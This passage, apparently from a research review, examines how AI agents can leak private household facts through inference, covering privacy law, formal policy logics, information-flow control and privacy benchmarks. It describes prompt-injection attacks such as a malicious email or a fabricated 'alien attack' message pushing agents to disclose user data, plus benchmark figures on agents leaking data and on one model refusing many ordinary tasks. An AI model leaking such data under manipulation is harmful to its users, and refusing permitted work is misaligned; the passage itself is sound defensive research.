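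Owning the account shouldn't entitle someone to the agent's conclusions about everyone else in the house. But the agent can't give every resident a veto over every fact about them, because a family of five would then need five approvals to book a kennel. A reasonable compromise is to let whoever makes an arrangement decide about the ordinary messages it requires, and to let each adult decide about conclusions about themselves, such as where they have been or whether they are ill. This still wouldn't protect a woman whose husband controls her phone, since he can give the agent permission in her name.

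### Learning one person's preferences

An agent could also learn from what its user has allowed before. Guo and colleagues gave language models one participant's answers for six scenarios and asked them to predict that person's answers for a new one. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seeing the person's earlier answers improved accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. Of the 12 models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer mistakes of both kinds, sharing what the person wouldn't and withholding what they would. A model that is wrong more than a quarter of the time can usefully suggest an answer to the user, but is hardly reliable enough to send messages on its own.

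*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ARIEL, a system that reuses a user's past decision only if it logically implies the new one. ARIEL describes every request by the five parameters of contextual integrity. A language model reads the user's past decisions and arranges the parameter values in hierarchies, for example from less to more sensitive data. The model then places each new request in these hierarchies, and a fixed rule compares it with each earlier request. If the user let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account, the rule also lets the same bank have part of the number for the same purpose. If no past decision implies an answer, the agent asks the user.

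Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on public data about home assistants and education. They measured F1, which combines the share of the system's approvals that were correct with the share of the user's approvals that it found. Compared with showing a language model the past decisions, ARIEL reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by up to 40.6%, which would raise a score of 0.80 to about 0.88. ARIEL worked with as few as 20 past decisions, and the user can see which one the agent relied on.

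ARIEL assumes requesters are honest and considers one request at a time. Both cause problems with the pushchair buyer. Suppose a parent once let the agent give a buyer the family's home address so he could collect a bicycle. If the system ranks the dog's whereabouts, the heating and the grocery date as less sensitive than an address, it can approve all three for the new buyer. Each approval follows correctly from the parent's decision, but the parent never agreed to reveal that the house is empty. The system would have to compare each new request with everything the recipient already knows, as well as with what the user has approved.

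In *PrivacyReasoner*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to predict people's worries about privacy. Their system reads a person's old comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, and summarises the person's experiences, personality, awareness of privacy, demographics and culture. It then selects the parts of this profile relevant to a new story and writes a comment the person might post. A second model identifies which of 14 concerns, such as invasive monitoring or lack of consent, appear in the real comment and which appear in the imitation.

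The system's average F1 score across the 14 concerns was 0.473. A much simpler method, which retrieved and summarised the person's most relevant old comments, scored 0.449, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.335. Using a person's history helps, but the elaborate profile adds little. The test also measured what people complain about on a forum, which may differ from what they let an agent share. Performance kept improving as the system read up to 500 comments, far more than most people have ever written about privacy. An agent using this method would first have to infer someone's personality and cultural background, which many people would consider an invasion of privacy.

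### Law as a source of norms

Surveys and past decisions show what people accept, but the law sets some limits regardless. European Union law goes furthest in protecting facts that allow others to infer sensitive information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process data that reveals things such as health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In a 2022 case about public declarations of interests in Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner falls under this rule, because readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.

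The court took the same approach in two later cases. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong, and even if the company wasn't looking for it. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data, even if the customer needs no prescription and may be buying for someone else.

These rulings come close to the common-sense view that the norm for a conclusion should also cover the data that reveals it. They share that view's main difficulty, which is deciding when a clue is too weak to matter. A kosher grocery order might count as religious data, and none of the three rulings sets a minimum probability. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, so it restricts the company that runs the agent much more than the parent who uses it.

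A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's reform package, would have reversed much of what the court had decided by limiting the special protection to data that directly reveals a sensitive trait. The proposal the Commission published in November 2025 left this change out but added an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI systems despite efforts to avoid or remove it.

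The California Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, attitudes or psychological tendencies. A profile like the one in *PrivacyReasoner* would probably qualify if a business kept it. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose these inferences, including ones it generated itself, to consumers who ask. But the right to deletion applies only to information that a business collected from the consumer. A family could therefore find out that a company has labelled them frequent travellers but have no right to make it delete the label.

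California also lets people limit how a business uses sensitive information, such as their precise location, but only if the business uses it to infer characteristics about them. An agent that uses a location to order a taxi may therefore have different duties from one that uses the same location to guess the user's religion.

The US Federal Trade Commission has dealt with location data case by case. In 2024 it alleged that the data broker X-Mode had built an advertising audience of people who had visited both certain specialist doctors and a pharmacy around Columbus, Ohio. This is a compositional inference, since someone who visits both is more likely to be a patient than someone who visits only a pharmacy. The resulting order restricts the sale and sharing of data about visits to sensitive places, including medical facilities, places of worship and shelters for survivors of domestic violence.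 A later order against another broker, Mobilewalla, also covers data that identifies a person's home. These orders bind only the companies they name, but they give designers a list of places for which an agent should handle location data carefully.

None of these laws directly determines whether an agent may reveal that a house is empty. Being on holiday isn't one of the GDPR's sensitive categories, and the neighbour isn't a data broker. The company behind the agent does have a general duty under the GDPR to use no more data than a purpose requires, but someone still has to decide what data a message to the neighbour requires.

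Even where the law gives an answer, a language model may misapply it. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, tested models on 214 information flows from court cases about HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. The most accurate setup was right 87.8% of the time, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Because so few of the flows were prohibited, a model could score well overall while allowing most of those that were. Thornton and colleagues conclude that an accountable person or institution should write the policy, and that software outside the model should enforce it.

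## Writing the norms down as rules

Software outside the model can enforce a policy only if the policy is precise enough for a program to check. The most precise policies are written in formal logic, and the least precise in ordinary prose for a model to interpret. Any policy a family chooses has to account for the buyer of the pushchair, who learns about the dog, the heating and the groceries in three separate answers.

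### Norms in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what has already happened and what must happen later. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and a colleague used it to write down flow norms. Their norms specify whom the information is about, how it is sent, and what the people involved have done or must do afterwards. They found that the logic could express many of the privacy ideas in American laws on medical records, banking and children's data.

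A positive norm says that someone may send a message if a condition holds. A negative norm says that they may send it only if a condition holds. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, extended the logic until it could express most of the privacy rules in two of those laws, on banking and on medical records. They explain that a message complies if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm:

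send(p₁, p₂, m) ⊃ (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

Here p₁ sends message m to p₂, each φ⁺ is a positive norm, and each φ⁻ is a negative norm. The symbols ⊃, ∨ and ∧ mean "implies", "or" and "and". If no positive norm permits a message, the sender can't send it.

Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, give a simplified medical example. Suppose p₁ sends p₂ a message m at time τ, and the message carries some attribute t of a person q, such as q's blood type. At least one of these conditions must then hold:

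| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| ¬attr_in(t, phi) | The attribute isn't protected health information, so the rule doesn't apply |
| inrole(p₂, doctorOf(q), τ) ∧ purp(m, treatment) | The recipient is q's doctor at that time, and the purpose is treatment |
| ∃τ′. (τ′ < τ ∧ consents(q, sendaction(p₁, p₂, (q, t)), τ′)) | At some earlier time, q consented to this sender giving this attribute to this recipient |

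A family could write a rule of the same form. The agent may send information about the family's absence only if the recipient is looking after the house, or if a parent has already agreed that this recipient can know.

A program can look up who is looking after the house and what a parent has agreed to, but not the purpose of a message. Datta and colleagues therefore allow a condition to be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks what it can against the records and returns the remaining conditions for a person to judge. They designed it mainly for audits but note that it can also run before an action. An agent could use it to ask a parent one narrow question, such as whether the aunt is looking after the house this week, instead of asking for approval of a whole message.

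### Listing the inferences

DeYoung and colleagues' logic can also represent inferences. A "computation rule" pairs a set of attributes with another attribute that follows from them. Their example is ({street, city, state}, postal-code), because anyone who knows the first three can look up the fourth. A message counts as containing everything that follows from its contents, so a norm against sending someone's postal code also covers a message that gives the rest of the address. The family could add this rule:

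({heating low, groceries paused, dog boarded}, family away)

A message with all three facts would then count as a message about the family's absence, even if it never mentioned a holiday.

The three answers to the buyer would still get through, because each contains one fact from which the rule derives nothing. After every message, the logic adds the new contents to the buyer's knowledge, along with anything that now follows. After the third answer, it correctly shows that he knows the family is away. But the norms apply to the contents of the message, not to what the recipient will know after reading it.

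Norms in this logic can refer to earlier messages, so they can close this gap. The family could forbid the agent from giving anyone the grocery date after telling them about the dog and the heating. A more general norm would depend on what the recipient will know once the message arrives. But both norms work only for inferences that somebody has listed.

Postal codes are easy to list because the connection is fixed and public. The clues to a holiday are much more varied, and include redirected post, an airport parking booking and an out-of-office reply. Computation rules also have no probabilities, so these three facts either establish the absence or they don't, whether or not there are builders in the house. The rules apply to everybody alike, even though a dog in kennels suggests a holiday for one family and is routine for another. DeYoung and colleagues considered rules about particular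 people but left them for later, because it was unclear how to enforce a rule that holds only for some people.

If nobody can list the inferences, the family could forbid the outcome instead: "Don't let strangers work out that we're away." Laws sometimes state only the outcome too. DeYoung and colleagues left out a section of the banking law that tells government agencies to set "appropriate standards" for protecting customers' records, because it doesn't say how. A house-sitter would understand the family's instruction, but a program can't check a message against it without some account of what strangers can work out.

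Applying the logic also requires knowing what a message contains. DeYoung and colleagues leave this to an "oracle", an unspecified source of correct answers. Language models can now supply some of those answers. Thornton and colleagues had models label 105 synthetic documents from a clinic. The models assigned the right sensitivity level to 78–86% of the documents, but the worst model reproduced the list of roles allowed to see a document only 23% of the time. When the researchers repeated the labelling five times with the same request, between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions changed, depending on the model and its settings.

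These results suggest that models are better at describing a document than at deciding who should see it. Working out what several facts imply is more like describing, so a model may be reasonably good at it. Thornton and colleagues don't settle this, because their system records what a document implies but doesn't use that information to decide access.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and keeps it attached as the data moves through a system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents in a system called FIDES. One kind of label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets only the readers that both labels allow. A family might choose these labels:

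| Data | Allowed readers |
|---|---|
| The heating is in economy mode | Heating engineer, neighbour, aunt |
| Groceries are paused until the 19th | Grocer, neighbour, aunt |
| The dog is in kennels | Kennel, vet, neighbour, aunt |
| Anything derived from all three | Neighbour, aunt |

Before the agent sends a message, a fixed program checks that every recipient is on the list. The heating engineer therefore can't receive the conclusion "away until the 19th", even if a malicious email tricks the model into trying to send it. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the data an agent reads contains hidden instructions.

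These labels work well when the agent draws the conclusion itself. But anyone allowed to read all three facts is also allowed to read the conclusion, which is close to the industry view that an inferred fact falls under the norms for its sources. Parents who would tell the neighbour any of the facts, but not that the house is empty, cannot express that preference with these labels.

The labels don't help much with the pushchair buyer either, because he combines the facts himself. FIDES gives him all three answers if the family has listed buyers as readers of each fact. If the family hasn't listed buyers for any of them, FIDES blocks all three answers, including the one about the dog, which he could reasonably want because he is bringing a toddler.

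A model's output might depend on anything the model has read, so by default it inherits the labels of all of it. After reading the kennel booking, the agent couldn't write to the engineer about the thermostat. FIDES avoids this by storing restricted data under a name that the planning model can pass along without reading the contents. If the planning model needs to know something about the contents, a separate model without any tools reads them and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy can be more lenient with such short answers, because they can't carry much stolen text or a malicious instruction. That leniency would be a mistake in a household, because a yes or no is enough to reveal whether anyone is home.

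Like FIDES, CaMeL (also from 2025) keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the agent's actions, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Such systems can also attach capabilities to data, which are permissions for what the agent may do with it. A capability could stop the agent from sending the kennel dates to a stranger, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending one person three facts that are each allowed, unless the policy also accounted for earlier messages.

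The gate that Thornton and colleagues built deliberately ignores earlier requests so that identical requests always get identical decisions, but this also prevents it from detecting when someone is collecting facts over several requests. Any check that considers one message at a time has the same limitation. If each of the three answers to the buyer would be acceptable on its own, the check allows them all. It could block the last answer only by also refusing it to people who know nothing else about the family.

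Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could easily be extended to check the agent's past actions. The family could then add a rule that no buyer may receive more than one of the three facts. This would stop the buyer, but somebody would have to think of the three facts in advance.

### Filters and policies for each task

A designer can restrict the data an agent can access instead of checking its messages. In *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024), one model selects the data that a task requires before any contact with the outside party. A second model then talks to that party and can access only the selected data.

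The method is meant to protect against people who lie about the situation. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when it receives a message saying that aliens will attack the Earth unless it reveals the user's age. When an agent running Gemini Ultra received a single message of this kind, the share of private data it protected fell from 94% to 45%. With the filter, the share was 97%, because the agent can't reveal data it doesn't have.

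This would probably work well for the pushchair. The agent needs to know the price, the condition and where to collect it, but not where the dog is. If the buyer asked about the dog, the agent would have to ask a parent or say it didn't know. Bagdasarian and colleagues allow the agent to ask, though a parent who approved three such questions on three different days would recreate the original problem. Collection times are also a problem because the sale requires them, and if the earliest date the agent can offer is the 20th, the buyer may guess why.

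The filter is weaker when several tasks involve the same person. On Monday, the agent tells the neighbour about the grocery pause because they share an order. On Tuesday, she asks whether the dog would like a walk, and the agent tells her the dog is in kennels. The filter lets each fact through because the task needs it, but together they suggest that the user is away. Even within one task, the filter is instructed to check the user's data field by field, so it may miss what two fields reveal together. Bagdasarian and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, so their results don't show how much someone could learn from a longer conversation.

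*Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) proposes writing a new policy for every task, because no fixed policy can anticipate every situation. Whether an agent should delete an email, for example, depends on the email's contents and the user's reason for deleting it. In the framework, called Conseca, a language model receives the user's request, some trusted context and a description of the available tools, and writes a policy for that task. A separate program then checks each proposed action against the policy. If the program blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can propose something else or ask the user to confirm.

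For the pushchair, the model might write a policy that lets the agent discuss only the pushchair and its collection. That would block the three answers without anyone having to list kennels or thermostats as clues. But the model has to think of this restriction when it writes the policy, because the program checks only what the policy contains. A policy for one task is also unlikely to cover facts the agent shared during another. A designer could fix this by keeping a log of what the agent has told each person and including it in the trusted context. The same log would help AirGapAgent's filter.

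*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Conseca because its guarantees hold only if the language model that writes the policy is safe. The paper also warns that an attacker who controls the model that plans the actions can use it to look for harmful actions that the policy happens to allow. A person can read the policies, which is some protection, but a parent whose agent runs 12 errands a day probably won't read the policy for each one.

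### When a refusal gives the answer

All of these systems sometimes block a message, and the recipient can learn something from the block. Database researchers met this problem long before language models existed, in their work on inference control. Their goal was to let people ask for statistics about a group without revealing any one person's data. An obvious method is to refuse any query whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal somebody's data.

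Suppose a payroll database has revealed that the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Carol is £90,000. Someone then asks for the highest salary between Ann and Ben. If that salary is also £90,000, the database can answer, because Carol could earn that much or less. If it is lower, the answer would reveal that Carol earns £90,000, so the database refuses. But anyone who knows how the database works can conclude from the refusal that Carol earns £90,000, because the database would otherwise have answered.

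Simulatable auditing solves this by deciding whether to refuse without looking at the secret data. The program uses only the queries and the answers it has already given. Since some possible answer to the second query would reveal Carol's salary, the program refuses whether or not the true answer would. The person asking could have predicted this refusal, so they learn nothing from it. The disadvantage is that the program refuses many queries it could have answered safely.

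The same thing happens if the buyer asks whether anyone will be home on Thursday. An agent that says yes when somebody will be home, and declines to answer otherwise, reveals by declining that the house will be empty. Suppose again that such a house is empty in 5% of weeks. If the agent declines only in those weeks, a refusal raises the probability that the house will be empty from 5% to 100%. If it also declines in half of the other weeks, a refusal raises the probability to about 10%. If it always declines, the probability stays at 5%.

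The agent should therefore decide whether to answer before it looks at the calendar, and give strangers the same reply every week. The rule has to cover questions about the dog and the heating too, because if the agent chats about the dog for most of the year and stops in August, strangers can infer that the family is away. The family may find the rule annoying, since for most of the year the agent will be refusing to tell people that somebody is home.

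Delays and actions can reveal information in the same way. If the agent replies immediately in ordinary weeks but has to ask a parent first during a holiday, the buyer may notice the pause. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools an agent calls may learn a little from its choices. FIDES doesn't prevent this, because full prevention would require noninterference, which they also consider too restrictive.

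The agent could also lie and say that somebody is always home. This would pass Bagdasarian and colleagues' test, which counts an inaccurate answer as protecting the data. But an agent that lies to a buyer may also be willing to lie to the aunt, and the family would have to decide when it may lie. A standard refusal gives similar protection without that problem.

### Norms in ordinary language

AI companies write norms for their models in prose, as OpenAI does in its *Model Spec* (2025). One of the document's goals is to prevent serious harm to users "or others", and "others" would include the cleaner and the neighbour. In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI says that a model should never give detailed instructions for violating someone's privacy, and mentions this alongside instructions for building a bomb.

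Neither statement is much help with facts that are harmless separately. A rule about instructions for violating privacy applies to a user who wants to spy on somebody, whereas the parents only want to sell a pushchair. The goal of preventing harm does cover a burglary, but it doesn't tell the agent which answer to withhold. A family, or the company that makes its agent, would need something more specific. Three possible drafts are:

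- **Banned facts:** "Never tell anyone outside the household about the heating, the grocery deliveries or where the dog is."
- **Banned conclusions:** "Never tell anyone outside the household that the house is empty, or when it will be."
- **A principle with reasons:** "A stranger who works out that the house is empty could burgle it. Before you tell outsiders anything about our movements, consider what they could work out from it and from what they already know, whether they need it, and how far we trust them. If you won't answer a question while we're away, don't answer it when we're at home."

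The drafts give different results in ordinary situations:

| Situation | What the agent should do | Banned facts | Banned conclusions | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kennel needs the dates of the dog's stay | Tell it | Refuses | Tells it | Tells it |
| The aunt asks how long to water the plants | Say "until the 19th" | Tells her | Refuses | Tells her |
| A firefighter asks whether anyone is inside | Answer | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
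| The buyer asks about the dog, the heating and the groceries | Stop before he can work it out | Refuses all three | Answers all three | Stops, if the agent connects the questions |
| The buyer asks when the family gets back | Refuse | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| A man posing as the kennel's driver asks when to bring the dog home | Refuse | Refuses | Answers | Probably answers |

The list of banned facts stops the buyer, but also the kennel booking. It still lets the agent tell the buyer when the family gets back, because that isn't on the list. The family could add the return date, the newspapers, the post and the airport parking, but every addition would block another errand. Exceptions for the kennel and the grocer would help, and would gradually turn the list into something like the formal norms of Barth and colleagues.

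The list of banned conclusions is closer to what the family cares about, but it covers only what the agent states. Changing "tell" to "reveal" would cover the buyer's three questions, but then the agent needs to know how strong a clue has to be to count as revealing something. A low threshold would stop it from giving the kennel the booking dates, and a high one would let the buyer learn two of the three facts. Researchers have tried putting a rule against combining sources in an agent's prompt, but that wouldn't help here because the buyer combines them.

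The principle does best because it explains what the family is afraid of, so the agent can apply it to clues that nobody listed. The agent could work out that the porch light matters, or that there is no reason to be secretive with a firefighter. But the principle relies on the agent's judgement, which may vary from day to day. An overcautious agent might refuse to tell a courier when to deliver a parcel. If something goes wrong, it is also harder to show that the agent broke a principle than a rule.

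The man posing as the driver is a problem for all three drafts. The ban on certain facts stops him only because it would also stop the real driver. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue informally that this is unavoidable. A fixed rule against an action blocks people with a good reason for it, while a rule that allows the action admits anyone who can invent a good reason. They also find that agents can treat permission for one disclosure as covering another in the same message. The driver might ask when the dog returns, which the agent is allowed to tell the kennel, and also ask where the family is staying.

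The agent could get more evidence about the driver by calling the kennel on the number it used for the booking. The family can also combine the drafts. A program outside the model could block any message that tells a stranger the house is empty, since a plain statement of this kind is fairly easy to detect. The model could apply the principle to everything else, using a log of what it has already told each person.

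## Testing whether an agent follows the norms

A family that gives its agent a principle still has to find out how often the agent follows it. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases with a rule for scoring what the agent does. Most benchmarks count a violation only when the agent states a protected fact to the wrong person. Under that rule, the agent that told the pushchair buyer about the dog, the heating and the groceries committed no violation, because it never said the family was away.

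### Tests that count stated facts

Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with ConfAIde, which uses short written scenarios. In PrivacyLens (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a model reads a prepared record of tool calls and writes one message. CIMemories (2025) gives the model a long memory of its user, and CI-Work (2026) has it search a simulated office. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests agents shared by a whole team. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests agents that use a person's apps. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tests a fictional woman's assistant as it works with her email, calendar, contacts and files.

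Two of the scores below come from later papers. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of PrivacyLens, and *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) gives an average for CIMemories.

| Test | What counts as a violation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ConfAIde, 496 scenarios | The model breaks the norm that people would expect in the scenario | GPT-4 did so in 39% of scenarios, according to Qiao and colleagues |
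| PrivacyLens, 493 cases | The final message reveals a listed fact | An undefended agent finished the task without a leak in 48.5% of cases, according to Staab and colleagues |
| CIMemories, 10 users with about 147 facts each | The model uses a remembered fact in a task where it doesn't belong | 19.95% on average for OpenAI models, according to Priyanshu and colleagues |
| CI-Work, 125 starting scenarios | The agent passes on a sensitive entry that it found next to a necessary one | Agents that completed more of the task tended to leak more |
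| PiSAs, 265 scenarios | An unsuitable fact enters the summary the agent decides from, or any fact reaches a colleague who shouldn't have it | A single agent used 19.3% to 49.5% of the unsuitable facts, depending on the model |
| *Capable but Careless*, 117 scenarios | The message, post or calendar entry includes a listed item | 15 agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios on average |
| *AgentSCOPE*, 62 scenarios | Unnecessary sensitive data appears at any stage, including what a tool returns to the agent | 24% to 40% in the final output, but 82% to 94% at some stage |

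The 67.9% figure is high partly because Goel and Gurevych searched for requests that produce leaks. They had a language model alter ordinary requests and kept the versions in which smaller models finished the task and leaked. The differences between agents are therefore more informative than the average. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and included everything necessary in 81.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything necessary in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%. A benchmark that reported only leaks would favor agents that refuse tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of the tasks and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

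In one of Goel and Gurevych's runs, a user asks the agent to check the to-do list and send Nora a quick message with what remains. Claude Opus 4.7 sends her all 12 items, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. Most people would have left those out of a status update. But the request could also mean the whole list, so the score partly measures how well the agent guesses what the user meant.

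PiSAs reports results for newer models, all given a strong instruction to protect privacy. Across three attempts at each task, a single agent running GPT-6 Astra used 19.3% of the unsuitable facts at least once, and one running Claude Fable 5.1 used 40.3%. The GPT-6 Astra agent reached the correct decision 76.3% of the time, and the Claude Fable 5.1 agent 83.3%. Gupta and colleagues also measured which kinds of unsuitable facts GPT-5.6 Sol used. It used only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, but 42.9% of facts that looked relevant and weren't, and 35.7% of private details attached to a necessary fact, such as the medical reason why someone is busy from 10 to 11. An agent would probably use the facts about the empty house too, because each is relevant to a question somebody has asked.

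The number of violations a test finds can depend as much on where researchers look as on which model they test. When Gupta and colleagues gave a team's agents shared and private memories, the agents included fewer unsuitable facts in their messages to each other. But the percentage of facts that became available to the wrong person rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, because the agents wrote them into the shared memory.

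*AgentSCOPE*'s much higher figure of 82% to 94% is less worrying than it sounds, because it mostly reflects how people give instructions and how email and calendar tools work. Ngong and colleagues count a violation whenever a user tells the assistant more than it needs. They also count one if the assistant opens the calendar to see which meetings its user will miss and the calendar also returns a fertility appointment, even if the assistant tells nobody. An assistant can't stop users from oversharing, and it often can't control what a tool returns.

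A change of audience may also affect how often agents violate the norms. Priyanshu and colleagues put agents running OpenAI models on a simulated social network for a month and measured a violation rate of 45.30%, more than twice the CIMemories average. The task also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the other agents.

### TOP-Bench

Qiao and colleagues designed TOP-Bench specifically for the mosaic effect, and none of its 300 cases involves an attacker. They built each case by starting with a sensitive conclusion and breaking it into harmless pieces, because if they had generated tool outputs first and then looked for a secret in them, the outputs would rarely have fitted together.

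Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 took turns as writer and critic. The writer produced the pieces of information and an ordinary request that would lead an agent to collect them. The critic rejected the case if the pieces together didn't support the conclusion, or if any single piece revealed it. The researchers dropped any case that failed five times. They then matched each remaining piece to a realistic tool, drawing on a library of more than 27,000, and added one or two irrelevant tools, such as a weather lookup.

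In 37.3% of cases, the largest group, the agent has to connect different parts of someone's life. For example, a flight to a city known for its hospitals and a search for specialist clinics suggest an illness. In other cases it has to look up what a code name means, notice a pattern in someone's meals and pharmacy purchases, or work out a person's politics from their contacts.

The test has three rounds. In the first, the agent chooses tools. In the second, it receives the results and writes an answer, and a judge model records explicit leakage if the answer reveals the secret. In the third, the researchers name the secret and ask the agent whether the evidence is enough to infer it fully. If the agent says yes, they record implicit leakage. Overall leakage counts cases with either kind.

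| Model | Tasks completed | Explicit | Implicit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, plain version | 99.00% | 35.67% | 71.67% | 79.33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.00% | 27.00% | 69.00% | 76.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.33% | 37.67% | 55.33% | 68.67% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 98.33% | 30.33% | 47.67% | 60.67% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.00% | 33.33% | 32.33% | 52.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.67% | 21.67% | 20.00% | 35.33% |
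| Average | 98.05% | 30.95% | 49.33% | 62.11% |

The explicit figure is the most useful here. In almost a third of cases, an agent given an ordinary task inferred a secret that no single source contained and revealed it in its answer. Two design details probably affect this number. The prompt asked for "a thorough and supportive answer", which encourages an agent to use everything it has found. The case format has no separate entry for the recipient. Unless the request names one, the agent may only be telling users something about their own lives, which under contextual integrity is very different from telling their manager.

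The implicit figure is much harder to interpret. Every case is in the benchmark because the evidence, taken together, supports the secret, so the correct answer to the last question is always yes. An agent that understood all 300 cases and revealed nothing would score 0% for explicit leakage and 100% for implicit leakage, while one that understood nothing could score 0% for both. For that question, the agent is also told to act as a classifier and reply only yes or no, so it isn't deciding what to tell anyone.

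Qiao and colleagues regard the implicit figure as a lower bound on how often agents make the inference without saying so, because a weak model may miss the connection even when asked. But a question that names the secret also helps the model find it. A person who sees a kennel booking and a low thermostat may think nothing of them until somebody asks, "Could this family be away?" Likewise, an agent that answers yes to that question hasn't shown that it made the inference while writing its original answer.

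The scores are further evidence that the question is a poor measure. GPT-5.2's explicit and implicit rates add up to 41.67%, but its overall rate is 35.33%, so both kinds of leakage occurred in only about 6% of cases. In another 15%, the judge found the secret in GPT-5.2's answer, but GPT-5.2 then said that the secret couldn't be fully inferred. Perhaps the model took "fully" to require near certainty, or the judge counted strong hints as statements. Either way, answering no doesn't mean that the agent failed to make the connection.

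The choice of measure also changes which model looks safe. DeepSeek V3.2 has the second-lowest explicit leakage and the second-highest overall leakage. For a family choosing an agent, the explicit ranking is more relevant, though it misses hints. InferPriv's method, in which a second model guesses from the reply alone, would count those better.

### What causes the leaks

Qiao and colleagues propose three causes and have the best evidence for the first. They added cues about the social situation to 100 of the cases, such as a note that an expense summary will go to the finance department and should include only items for reimbursement. Average explicit leakage fell from 25.17% to 13.00%. They conclude that the models can respect a norm but don't take it into account unless something reminds them.

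That is plausible, but the cues do more than remind the model. The note about the finance department is practically an instruction. Another cue, that calendar entries are provisional and may not reflect what happened, weakens the evidence for the secret. A model that then leaves out the conclusion may just be less sure of it, without having become more discreet. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the undefended rate for what seem to be the same cued cases is 21.67%.

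The second proposed cause of leakage is reasoning itself. Qiao and colleagues note that three models with visible reasoning leaked more than GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.2, which they class as models without it. But they analyse GLM-4.7's reasoning elsewhere in the paper, which leaves GPT-5.2 as the only model in the second group. The closest comparison available is between the two versions of Qwen3-235B. The thinking version leaked less overall (60.67% against 79.33%) and had less explicit leakage. Qiao and colleagues leave the plain version out of their comparison because they attribute its leakage to poor filtering of its answers. In InferPriv, more reasoning slightly reduced what a recipient could infer from GPT-6.1 Sol's messages. These results give little reason to think that turning off an agent's reasoning would protect a family.

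They also argue that reasoning models are hard to steer away from a conclusion once they have started reasoning towards it. The social cues lowered explicit leakage by only 7 points for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, compared with 20 for the plain version. But implicit leakage fell by 28 points for the thinking version, the largest drop of any model.

The researchers also found that, in Gemini 3 Flash, over 95% of explicit leaks began at the stage where the model combines information from several sources. This is nearly true by definition, because they had removed every case in which one source was enough.

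### Questions to several agents

In TOP-Bench, a single agent has all the facts. A home might instead have separate agents for the heating, the groceries and the kennel booking, and a stranger could ask each of them one question. Patil and colleagues test this arrangement in 119 scenarios, most of them involving organisational records. In one, the attacker wants to know which employees flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. One table links staff numbers to flights, another to payments, a third to names and departments, and a fourth to approvals. Each agent knows what kinds of tables the others hold, but not what is in them.

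The attacker is a language model, Qwen3-32B, which follows a correct plan supplied by the researchers and questions the agents one at a time. The scenarios also include harmless goals that require combining information in the same way, so an agent that refuses every question fails half the test. This is an improvement on TOP-Bench, where every case contains a secret.

| Undefended agents | Sensitive goal not reached | Harmless goal reached | Both, in the same pair |
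|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% | 68.9% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% | 65.9% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 63.6% | 44.3% |

The first two numbers for Qwen3-32B add up to 100%, so the questioner got the sensitive answer as often as the harmless one, 68.9% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rates were 65.9%. These agents did not distinguish between the two kinds of goal, so the attacks they "blocked" probably failed because something went wrong in the conversation.

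GPT-5 did make a distinction, which is surprising because each agent saw only its own table and the current question, not what the other agents had said. It may just have declined questions that sounded personal. That would help with names and payments, but a question about whether the dog is in kennels doesn't sound personal.

These results come from neat tables that share a staff number, so combining them requires matching rows more than understanding people's lives. Qwen3-32B also served as the attacker, the judge and one of the models under attack. The study is good evidence that undefended agents don't detect composition, but weaker evidence about how often a stranger would succeed in a real home.

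### A week of errands

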